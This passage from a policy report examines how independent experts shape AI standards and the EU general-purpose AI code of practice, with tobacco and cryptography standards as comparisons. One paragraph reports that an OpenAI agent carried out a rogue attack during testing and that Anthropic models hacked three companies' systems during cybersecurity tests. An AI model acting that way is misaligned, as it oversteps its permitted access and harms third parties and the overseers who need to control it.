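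A charitable grant paid for an expert to represent ANEC in JTC 21's first phase, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*. In 2025, ANEC set up its own task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. It also planned a fundamental rights checklist so that civil-society groups could compare the draft standards with the Act during the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC credited ANEC with a part in EN 18286 but did not name any clause that ANEC had changed.

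Two safety organisations also say they contribute to JTC 21: SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, and the AI Standards Lab, whose researchers draft text for standards committees. Neither seems to have published a comparison of a clause before and after its work, and no such comparison seems to exist for SC 42, the international committee.

Independent experts who haven't reported any changes may still have made some. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), so a researcher couldn't easily prove that she had won an important clause or that a company had removed it. Outsiders can buy the enquiry draft of EN 18286 and compare it with the published standard to find every "shall" that became a "should". But they'd miss everything the experts had settled before the enquiry, and they couldn't tell who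 had asked for a change. For now, the claim that independent experts improve AI standards is plausible but largely unverified.

### Cigarettes smoked by machine

Tobacco offers a much longer record of what companies do when health experts leave a standard to them. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, Bialous and Yach (2001) used the tobacco industry's internal documents to study ISO's committee on tobacco and tobacco products (TC 126). CORESTA, a research association made up largely of tobacco companies, supplied much of the committee's science and developed test methods that the committee turned into international standards. Industry scientists also sat on the national delegations, and public health groups played hardly any part.

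One of these standards specifies how a machine should smoke a cigarette so that a laboratory can measure the tar. The machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute and leaves open the tiny holes in the filter that dilute the smoke with air. Smokers often cover these holes with their fingers or lips, and they puff harder and more often if a cigarette gives them too little nicotine. A cigarette that produced little tar in the machine could therefore give a smoker a lot.

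Governments still relied on the figures. EU law limited tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette from the end of 1992 and to 10 milligrams from 2004, measured by the ISO method. Many governments also made companies print the figures on packets. Companies sold cigarettes with low figures as "light" or "mild", and many smokers thought these were safer. ISO's name and the lack of another widely accepted method seem to have been enough for the industry to achieve this without a respected doctor on the committee.

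Bialous and Yach concluded that ISO's tobacco standards were not adequate to guide regulation and that nobody could base a health claim on them. They urged health groups to get more involved in ISO's work, both directly and through their national standards bodies, rather than stay away from such a compromised committee.

Health bodies later did so, and they also worked outside ISO. In 2012, the World Health Organization's network of tobacco laboratories published a more intense method, based on a Canadian one. The machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the holes blocked. ISO published a similar method in 2018, and its tobacco test standards came to include a warning that machine measurements are not valid measures of human exposure or risk. When the Dutch public health institute RIVM tested 100 kinds of cigarette with the intense method in 2018, nearly all exceeded the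 EU's limits.

But the EU's 2014 tobacco directive had kept the old ISO method for those limits, so even after engagement changed the standards, companies could keep using a test that critics had discredited years before. It is also hard to say how much the health bodies achieved by taking part in ISO's work, since the World Health Organization was developing a rival method while courts and governments were turning against "light" cigarettes. An ordinary safety researcher has no laboratory network behind her and couldn't put nearly as much pressure on a committee.

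The case is still good evidence for two steps in the argument for joining: an industry will write a standard even if independent experts stay out, and governments may rely on that standard for decades. It doesn't show that health experts would have won better tests by joining in the 1970s. They might have been outvoted, and the industry could have advertised their participation.

### Who would write AI standards if safety researchers stayed away?

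If every safety researcher left JTC 21, academics, trade unionists and consumer advocates would still attend, and Commission officials would still review the drafts. But these groups already have trouble covering the work. Saint-Aubin told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even organisations with EU funding can't send someone to every working group. Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen civil-society organisations that specialised in AI policy how they would reword the Act's ambiguous requirements, and none replied. Safety researchers who stay away therefore can't count on someone else to do their work, especially on technical questions such as how to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

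Companies sometimes want different things from a standard. Small firms often prefer specific instructions because they can't afford lawyers and engineers to work out what a vague clause means. An expert from one such firm complained to Gornet that the committee heard too much from large companies. Gornet also found that Chinese companies sometimes join academics to block proposals from American companies. A consumer advocate or an academic can therefore find business allies on some clauses, whether or not safety researchers take part.

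If outsiders left, the committee might also produce nothing. One of Gornet's interviewees described working groups that were inactive because most of their members came from companies with no interest in publishing a standard. Small firms would suffer most, because large companies can pay for another way to show that they comply with the Act. The effect on safety would depend on what replaced the missing standard.

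Article 41 of the AI Act provides one possible replacement, common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself. The Commission may adopt them if the standards bodies turn down its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights or don't match the request. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Common specifications are harder to depart from, however, because a company that does so has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

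The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have already missed one deadline. The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2026, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. EN 18286 came out just in time, but in mid-2026 CEN and CENELEC had not yet adopted the risk management standard, as an ETUC update in CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* shows.

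The Commission nevertheless left the work with JTC 21. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It had proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk duties start once it decided that companies had enough support, for example from standards or common specifications. Parliament and the Council chose fixed later dates instead, which gave JTC 21 more time and the Commission less reason to change its mind. The Commission does not appear to have published any common specifications for high-risk AI since then, but it could still do so if the remaining standards are late or fail its assessment.

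If a boycott forced the Commission to act, as some researchers hope, the people who sit on JTC 21 might still do the drafting. Several of the experts whom Gornet interviewed doubted that the Commission had enough technical staff and expected it to turn to those same people. One liked this idea because the Commission could choose experts it trusted and keep lobbyists out. Another objected that this would abandon the consensus procedure that gives standards their legitimacy. The Commission might also invite independent researchers to lead the work, as it had already done for the code of practice on general-purpose AI.

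## What happened when safety researchers led the drafting of the EU code of practice?

In 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, safety researchers among them, to write the code of practice on general-purpose AI. Companies could comment and lobby but had no vote on the text. These researchers chose the wording themselves, whereas a safety researcher in JTC 21 has to persuade a committee to adopt hers. Companies use the code like a standard, to show that they comply with the AI Act, but it isn't a formal standard, so it can't show how a researcher would fare on a standards committee. It is a good test of what safety researchers do with much more power than a committee seat would give them.

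### Who wrote the safety chapter, and what it does for a company

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Its chairs were Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety, Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament, and Samwald is an AI researcher. They had six vice-chairs, including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies risks from advanced AI. The AI Office chose the experts partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose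 AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act requires companies with such models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is unclear what this means in practice. The code's safety chapter describes one way to do it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty to companies that sign the code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, declared the code adequate on 1 August 2025.

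Following the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that following it would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance" and said the code would serve until harmonised standards arrive. Yet *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the safety chapter, says the code does provide a presumption of conformity. If specialists overestimate the code's legal force, a company's customers may well do so too.

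The Commission could still strengthen the code by approving it through an implementing act, which would give it general validity in the EU, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025).

### Three provisions from first draft to final text

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text missed the Act's deadline of 2 May. The drafts changed a lot. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned participants that adopted suggestions might not survive into the final code. Three provisions show what happened to the safety chapter.

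#### Which risks a company must assess

The first draft already included a disputed taxonomy of systemic risks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued in *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft* that effort spent on some of the listed categories would leave too little for risks better supported by evidence.

The third draft made this dispute much worse. It asked companies to commit to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further work. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter by participants, the draft moved risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". Loss of control over AI stayed in the main framework. Under this draft, a company whose model could produce fake nude pictures of real people could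 have left that problem out of its assessment.

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

For other risks, a company must compile a list based on five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It then decides which risks on its list are systemic. The company can no longer ignore the fake nudes, but it can still conclude that they aren't a systemic risk. Under the chapter, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the company could point out that much simpler models can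 make such pictures too.

The drafters therefore restored rights to the code only partly. Academics had persuaded the drafters of the 2019 ethics guidelines to reduce long-term risks to a footnote. This time, people who took those risks seriously were writing the text, and it became compulsory to address loss of control but not discrimination. Independent experts seem to prioritize the risks they know best, so it matters which experts take part as well as how many.

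#### Tests by outsiders

The provisions on external evaluation changed less between drafts. The first draft included a measure on independent expert assessments, and the third still called for outside experts to evaluate models with systemic risk, as techUK (2025), a British trade association, reported. But the joint letter pointed out that these experts would look only at the risks the company had selected. By weakening the list of risks, the chairs had also weakened the external evaluations.

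The final chapter requires companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations have both the expertise and the security arrangements that the chapter demands.

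After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Safety researchers could use these rights without joining any committee. The rights benefit their profession, but also let the public learn about a model from someone other than its maker.

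The human-rights group WITNESS had complained in March about "a retreat from default third-party evaluation". In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS welcomed the independent testing in the final text but found that a more robust requirement was missing. That seems fair, since the final text kept the duty but also included a way to avoid it.

#### How much risk is acceptable

The drafters permanently dropped key performance indicators from the code. The first draft planned to use these more specific yardsticks to show whether a company had met the code's measures, and it suggested using many of them for the most severe risks. The third draft contained none, and its chairs told participants not to expect any in the final code. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

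The final chapter lets each company define its own tiers of risk and decide which ones are acceptable. This resembles the clause that lets a hiring company set its own maximum error ratio, though with more safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, the company must add a safety margin, and it may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) nevertheless found that the code gives companies "insufficient operational guidance" on how to turn such requirements into effective risk management.

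The drafters set numbers where they could. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But nobody knows how to measure the probability that a model will escape human control, let alone what probability would be acceptable. Companies may also have influenced the limits, because they could refuse to sign the voluntary code.

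### Leaving, staying and complaining

The third draft drew protests within weeks. Seven members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. They were alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They had negotiated the AI Act, which gave some authority to their view that the draft misread it.

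The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April 2025. It objected to the lack of safeguards for the right to information and to the tech industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. The deadline for written comments on the third draft had passed three days earlier, so the group gave up less influence than it would have by leaving at the start.

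Sixteen other organisations and individuals stayed and signed the joint letter to Virkkunen. They included 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on the governance of advanced AI. They answered three arguments for the chairs' approach:

| Argument for making rights risks optional | Answer in the joint letter |
|---|---|
| Companies can comply more easily if the code builds on safety frameworks they already use. | All but one of those frameworks fail to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. |
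| Harm to rights arises mainly in products built on a model, so the makers of those products should deal with it. | The Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks whatever duties other companies have. |
| A systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities. | Negotiators of the Act had rejected this reading as too narrow. |

The argument about products has some merit, because whether hiring software discriminates depends partly on how an employer uses it. But a model that can generate abuse images can do so before anyone builds a product on it. The argument about capabilities partly succeeded, because the final text still treats a link to high-impact capabilities as essential.

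The letter's signatories also raised the objection that opponents of joining a standards committee make, warning that without changes the code "could legitimise" a world in which companies treat the protection of rights as a business decision. They were still participating in the process when they wrote this, so staying did not stop them from saying publicly that the result might be harmful. They also suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". If so, companies had a kind of veto even though independent experts were writing the text.

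Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, thought companies had more direct influence too. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the groups found fifteen American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in workshops with the chairs. Civil-society groups, publishers and small firms mostly had to use emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online platform. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels.

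Regnier's reply is hard to reconcile with the third draft, in which the chairs listed "provider workshops" as a feature of the process. He could have made the better argument that the Act lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academia "may support the process". The chairs also had good reason to talk to companies, which know best what tests they can run on an unreleased model. None of this shows that the workshops weakened the code, but they gave companies an opportunity to argue their case, and other participants had no such opportunity.

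The final text drew more protests, from both parliamentarians and industry. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that several parliamentarians alleged that elements of public transparency had been removed at the last minute and the rules on risk assessment weakened. They also complained that most companies had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) acknowledged that the safety measures were now more streamlined, but called the code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act.

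### Did the protests change the text?

| Protest | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Members of Parliament write to Virkkunen in March 2025 | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights but can decide that they aren't systemic |
| Reporters Without Borders leaves in April | Freedom of expression and information appears among the examples of risks to consider |
| Sixteen participants sign the joint letter and stay | Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images also appear among the examples |
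| Campaign groups publish their findings on industry access | The Commission denies favouritism, and parliamentarians later allege that companies saw the final draft first |
| Members of Parliament protest again in July | The Commission and the AI Board approve the code on 1 August |

The spring protests overlapped too much for anyone to say which worked. The members of Parliament and the joint letter asked for much the same thing, and the drafters granted part of it. Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians, told Andrews that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. His claim is plausible, because lawmakers can embarrass the Commission and question whether a code matches the law, but he was crediting his own side. The safety chapter's chairs credited feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts in their closing statement, without saying who had changed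 what.

There is even less evidence that Reporters Without Borders had an effect by leaving. Freedom of information, its subject, does appear in the final text, but the people who stayed had asked for all fundamental rights to return, including that one. Its departure may have made their warnings more credible, or the chairs may have ignored it. The July protest clearly came too late to change anything, because the experts had already finished the text.

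The chairs, too, used their position to criticise the Commission. They wrote that they had assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, a channel for whistleblowers, and regular updates to the code, for example every two years. By August 2026 the AI Office had gained 38 more staff and the Commission had launched a whistleblower tool, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Others had also wanted these things, so the chairs can't claim all the credit.

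The safety researchers who led the drafting also called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". Thomas Metzinger had praised the 2019 ethics guidelines in similar terms, and the same caution applies to this claim.

### Who signed and who refused

Companies had a reason to sign even if they disliked the text, because those that declined would miss out on legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The list included Anthropic but no Chinese developers.

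Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It still had to comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. xAI, at least, found the chapter that safety researchers wrote easier to accept than the rest. That may mean the chapter was reasonable, or that it required little the company wasn't already willing to do.

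Virkkunen urged companies to sign because the code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She was using participation to promote the code, but she was telling companies that people like them had shaped it. On its web page, the Commission also says that "independent experts" prepared the code, which may matter more to the public. Nobody seems to have tested whether Bengio's name, or any other expert's, made companies, officials or customers trust the code more.

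Benifei, by contrast, said that companies had no excuse not to uphold the code, since they had "obtained important concessions". Concessions can weaken a text, but they can also help a regulator, because a company that helped shape a rule will find it harder to call that rule unworkable.

### The code since enforcement began

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's announcement named the risks that the most advanced companies must address: the four compulsory risks from the safety chapter plus threats to fundamental rights. The Commission had evidently adopted the researchers' list for enforcement, but it put fundamental rights alongside the other four risks, as the joint letter had called for the code to do.

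Later that month, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, in one set the AI Office asked about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which the safety chapter covers in detail. A signatory can answer by describing how it followed the chapter. The request then lets the AI Office check whether the company did what it promised, which is harder with a code that nobody enforces.

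Days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency fitted the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its AI agents had carried out a rogue attack during testing. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. One official thought the incidents showed why developers must monitor their models, and another left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

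Neither company seems to have used the code to excuse these incidents, and officials don't seem to have accused either of breaching it. Both companies had signed the code, and although this didn't prevent the attacks, that doesn't prove the text was weak. Under the safety chapter, companies are to isolate models in closed test environments so that the models can't copy themselves out, and to track serious incidents. The companies may have followed the chapter badly, or the drafters may have been too vague about how secure such an environment must be. The AI Office also had no power to fine anyone when the attacks took place.

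The code may have affected incident reporting. Writing for a company that sells compliance training, Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report with the authorities that the AI Act may not have required. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention cyberattacks as such. The code's safety chapter gives companies five days to report a serious cyberattack. Signatories may therefore tell regulators about incidents that other companies could choose not to report.

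Researchers have mostly treated the chapter as useful but incomplete. A commentary in AI Frontiers, published two days after the final text appeared, predicted that the chapter would push leading developers towards safer practices. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, based a sample safety framework for developers mainly on the chapter, but said the sample was not necessarily its ideal framework. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the chapter covers some problems typical of AI agents, such as collusion with other AI systems. These are judgements of the text. Nobody has yet shown how much the code has reduced risk in practice, and the AI Office has had its powers for only a few months.

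Companies are also still learning what they agreed to. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk, and turns part of it into a detailed checklist. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The experts who wrote the safety chapter finished their work in July 2025, but the taskforce gives signatories a permanent forum for discussing what the chapter means.

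## How can a committee member dissent?

Critics of the code of practice could attack its drafts in public because the Commission had published them. A researcher in JTC 21 has more formal ways to object to a draft, but outsiders can see few of them. Suppose the working group on a standard for hiring software changes a requirement for independent testing from "shall" to "should", and one member thinks the standard is now too weak to publish. These are her options, roughly in order of escalation:

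| Way to dissent | Who can use it | When | Do outsiders see it? | Can it stop the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Experts, and anyone during the public enquiry | Drafting and enquiry | Only if the author publishes it | No |
| Sustained opposition | Experts, with support from an important interest | Mainly before the enquiry | No | It can delay the text, but a majority can override it |
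| National "no" vote | National standards bodies | Enquiry and formal vote | Only if the body announces it | Yes, if enough countries join in |
| Stakeholder opinion | ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS | Enquiry and formal vote | Only if the organisation publishes it | No |
| Appeal | Usually a national body | After a disputed decision | Rarely | It can hold up approval |
| Minority position | National bodies and partner organisations | When a majority overrides them | No | No |
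| Public critique | Anyone, within the confidentiality rules | Most freely from the enquiry onwards | Yes | Not directly |
| Formal objection | EU member states and the European Parliament | Around or after citation | Yes, once the Commission decides | It can remove the presumption of conformity |
| Resignation | Anyone | Any time | If she announces it | Only if the committee needs her |

### Objecting inside the committee

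The researcher proposes replacement wording in a written comment and gives her reasons. The committee must decide how to respond to each comment from the enquiry, but it may reject any of them. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), if the committee holds a meeting to settle the comments, it must make it as easy as possible for commenters to take part. A researcher who never joined JTC 21 might therefore get to argue for her clause at least once.

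If the committee rejects a member's comment, she can keep objecting and hope the chair recognises this as sustained opposition. If the members can't reach consensus despite every effort and the chair is in doubt, the national bodies can decide by majority. They must then record any sustained opposition from national bodies and partner organisations. An individual expert has no right to appear in this record, so she needs a body such as DIN or ANEC to adopt her objection.

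This record is the closest thing to a minority position in the CEN-CENELEC rules. It stays in the committee's papers and doesn't appear in the standard that companies buy. Members of the European Commission's expert groups have a stronger right, because if they vote against a report, they can attach a document explaining why.

National votes are more powerful. Under CEN's rules, a standard passes if at least 55% of the countries that vote are in favour and these countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' population. Abstentions don't count. A few large countries can therefore block a text. If only the EU's members voted, Germany and France would fall just short of blocking it together, but could do so with one more country the size of Belgium.

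A country that votes "no" in the formal vote must give its reasons. Comments attached to a "yes" vote achieve very little, because the committee holds technical comments until the next review of the standard, which may be five years away. If our researcher has convinced the German committee that the clause is dangerous, she should ask it to vote "no" rather than "yes" with comments.

Opponents can also succeed without getting the project abandoned. If a second enquiry shows that the countries cannot agree, CEN and CENELEC can publish the text as another kind of document, such as a technical specification. Companies could still follow it, but it would not be a harmonised standard and so could not give them a presumption of conformity. This would be a good result for a safety researcher who objects mainly to that legal protection.

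CEN and CENELEC have made it harder to campaign for such a result. In January 2026 they barred members from formally discussing a document in official meetings, or circulating their positions on it through the official IT tools, while it is out for a vote. Members can still telephone each other, but a company with staff on ten national committees can coordinate privately more easily than a researcher who knows only her German colleagues.

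CEN-CENELEC's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization* explains that ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS may also each submit an "Opinion" during both the enquiry and the formal vote. The first three have had this right since 2017, and SBS has had it since September 2024. An Opinion does not count as a vote, but all voters can read it while the ballot is open, and the committee must decide afterwards what to do about it. Many national bodies have few AI specialists, so the main value of an Opinion is that a national body with no view of its own may read a consumer group's warning before voting.

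Decisions can also be appealed. If an appeal arrives after a successful formal vote, the Technical Board, which supervises the committees, can't simply approve the standard. ISO and IEC give the right of appeal to national bodies. A researcher would normally have to persuade an organisation to appeal for her, and her national body may well have voted for the text.

### What a member can say in public

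Under CEN and CENELEC's regulations, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. In a standard, "should" would make this only a recommendation, but the rule is stricter in practice. Pouget and colleagues report that experts cannot reveal the contents of working drafts or details of ongoing discussions.

CEN-CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* also bars members from revealing who said something or who that person works for, unless the person agrees or the information is in the official minutes. Members must also commit to accepting the decisions of their committee and the Technical Board. Presumably they may still criticise a decision but not obstruct it, since it would be odd to forbid members to criticise a standard that everyone else can criticise.

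During the drafting, our researcher therefore can't post the weakened clause online or say which company asked for "should". She can still do several things:

- She can say that she is a member and who pays for her time.
- She can probably publish the clause she proposed, because contributors may go on using their own material as long as this doesn't harm the use of the joint text. She would have to leave out how the committee reacted.
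- She can criticise the enquiry draft clause by clause once national bodies put it on sale, though copyright limits how much of it she can reproduce.
- She can compare the published standard with the AI Act and with her own earlier proposals.

She can also criticise the procedure, as the recognised stakeholder organisations do. In December 2022, ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS proposed that CEN and CENELEC define subjects on which they should not write standards, including fundamental rights and ethical values. ETUC (2024) wrote that, as far as it knew, the two bodies had still not addressed the proposal. In another published letter, ETUC (2024) objected to a plan to let the Technical Boards take decisions in sessions open only to their members. Organisations can publish serious complaints about CEN and CENELEC and keep their seats.

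The best time for a researcher to criticize a standard publicly is during the enquiry, when outsiders can check her criticism against the draft and the national bodies haven't finished voting. If she waits until the Commission has cited the standard, she needs a government or the European Parliament to act.

### Formal objections

Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 lets a member state or the European Parliament object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. A researcher can't object herself, but she can take her evidence to a ministry or a member of Parliament. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it may respond to an objection by keeping, restricting or withdrawing the standard's citation. The regulation also allows objections before a standard is cited, and the Commission can then refuse to cite it.

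In 2015, for example, the Commission restricted its citation of a standard on earth-moving machinery after Germany objected that drivers could not see well enough around their machines. Manufacturers could still rely on the rest of the standard, but following its visibility clause no longer gave them a presumption of conformity. A similar restriction would suit our example well because it would remove the legal protection for the weak testing clause while letting companies keep using the rest of the standard.

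The objector still has to show that the standard falls short of the law. The European Union (2012) stated in a recital to the regulation that legislators should define requirements precisely so that the standards bodies don't misinterpret them. The AI Act's phrase "judged to be acceptable" is vague. Germany could point to people a driver couldn't see, but a government that objects to a weak AI standard may have to argue about what "acceptable" means.

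### The fast track of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC took two decisions in autumn 2025 that gave dissenters fewer opportunities. On 30 September, according to ETUC, the Technical Boards postponed all new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. The postponement lasts until the responsible working group has dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. A researcher who loses an argument about testing therefore can't quickly propose a separate, stricter standard for it.

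Between 14 and 16 October, the boards adopted the package that moved six delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed standards to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) describes the fast-tracked drafts as covering trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These are among the subjects where a weak standard could do the most harm.

Skipping the formal vote denies the national bodies a vote on the text as it stands after the comments, and it denies ANEC and the other recognised organisations their second chance to submit an Opinion.

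CEN and CENELEC already allowed committees to skip the formal vote, but under their regulations a committee can normally do so only if it accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. If this condition also applies to the fast-tracked standards, a committee in a hurry has a reason to reject good technical comments, because accepting even one would mean holding the formal vote.

Several members of JTC 21 warned publicly that the package could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, and drafters argued that it was likely to harm standardisation. According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), several key people had gone on record against it by 23 October. The two bodies defended the measures as exceptional, targeted and temporary. They said they were relying on existing rules and the public enquiry would remain.

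The defence has some merit, because companies needed the standards before their duties began, and endless discussion also helps those who want no standard at all. But the fast track reduced the members' influence just as the committee was settling its most disputed texts. The objectors don't seem to have persuaded CEN and CENELEC to withdraw the fast track.

### Simon and Speck

Experts have sometimes stopped a standard. In 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published Simon and Speck, two families of block ciphers for small devices with little computing power. Block ciphers encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size. The NSA says that in 2014 the US national body proposed adding Simon and Speck to an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight cryptography.

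Many cryptographers suspected the NSA had earlier put a secret weakness into another standard, a random number generator called Dual EC. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* points out that the agency had also published Simon and Speck without a security analysis or an explanation of its design choices, both of which cryptographers consider mandatory. The NSA said it knew of no way for it or anyone else to break either cipher.

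The opponents asked for the missing explanation at meeting after meeting. Members of the NSA's design team edited the draft, so they also wrote the replies to comments, and they repeatedly answered that the decision to include the ciphers had already been made. Much of this history comes from experts who opposed the ciphers, but the ballots show how divided the countries were:

| Ballot result considered in | For | Against | Share in favour, without abstentions |
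|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The committee needed a two-thirds majority for approval. After the first ballot, the editors dropped the versions with the smallest blocks and promised to explain their design. A block cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and its security margin is the share of rounds that no known attack can reach. In its document, the NSA claimed a margin of at least 25% for every version. Opponents used the designers' own figures to calculate that no version of Speck had more than about 18%. The editors replied that the opponents had misunderstood the document.

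The second ballot narrowly reached two-thirds, enough for the secretariat to declare consensus. But the editors refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics hadn't published, and the experts concluded that sustained opposition remained. They sent out a third draft, which again fell short. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

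The opponents had several advantages that a lone safety researcher in JTC 21 lacks. They worked through national delegations with votes and could identify a missing document that any cryptographer would expect to see. The standard also already contained two other ciphers, as Tech Monitor reported, so governments and companies could manage without the new ones. Tomer Ashur, a cryptographer in the Belgian delegation, used Twitter to criticise the NSA's conduct. In justifying the cancellation, the working group mentioned the damage to ISO's reputation in the media, so the publicity seems to have helped.

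Yet the victory covered only one standard. According to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published two standards in November 2018 for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in shops and warehouses. A different committee handled them. When the cryptographers' committee cancelled its project, it stated that it was not judging the ciphers' security, so it gave the other committee no official reason to reject them.

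If researchers keep a weak AI testing method out of a JTC 21 standard, it could still appear in an ISO standard or in a standard for one industry. They would need someone to watch the other committees.

### Encrypted Media Extensions and OOXML

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the technical standards for the web. In 2013, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, joined W3C to oppose Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets browsers work with software that prevents people from copying films. American law can punish people who get around copy protection, even if they only want to find security flaws or make a film accessible to blind people. The EFF therefore proposed a compromise in which W3C could publish the standard if its members promised not to use such laws against people with legitimate aims like these.

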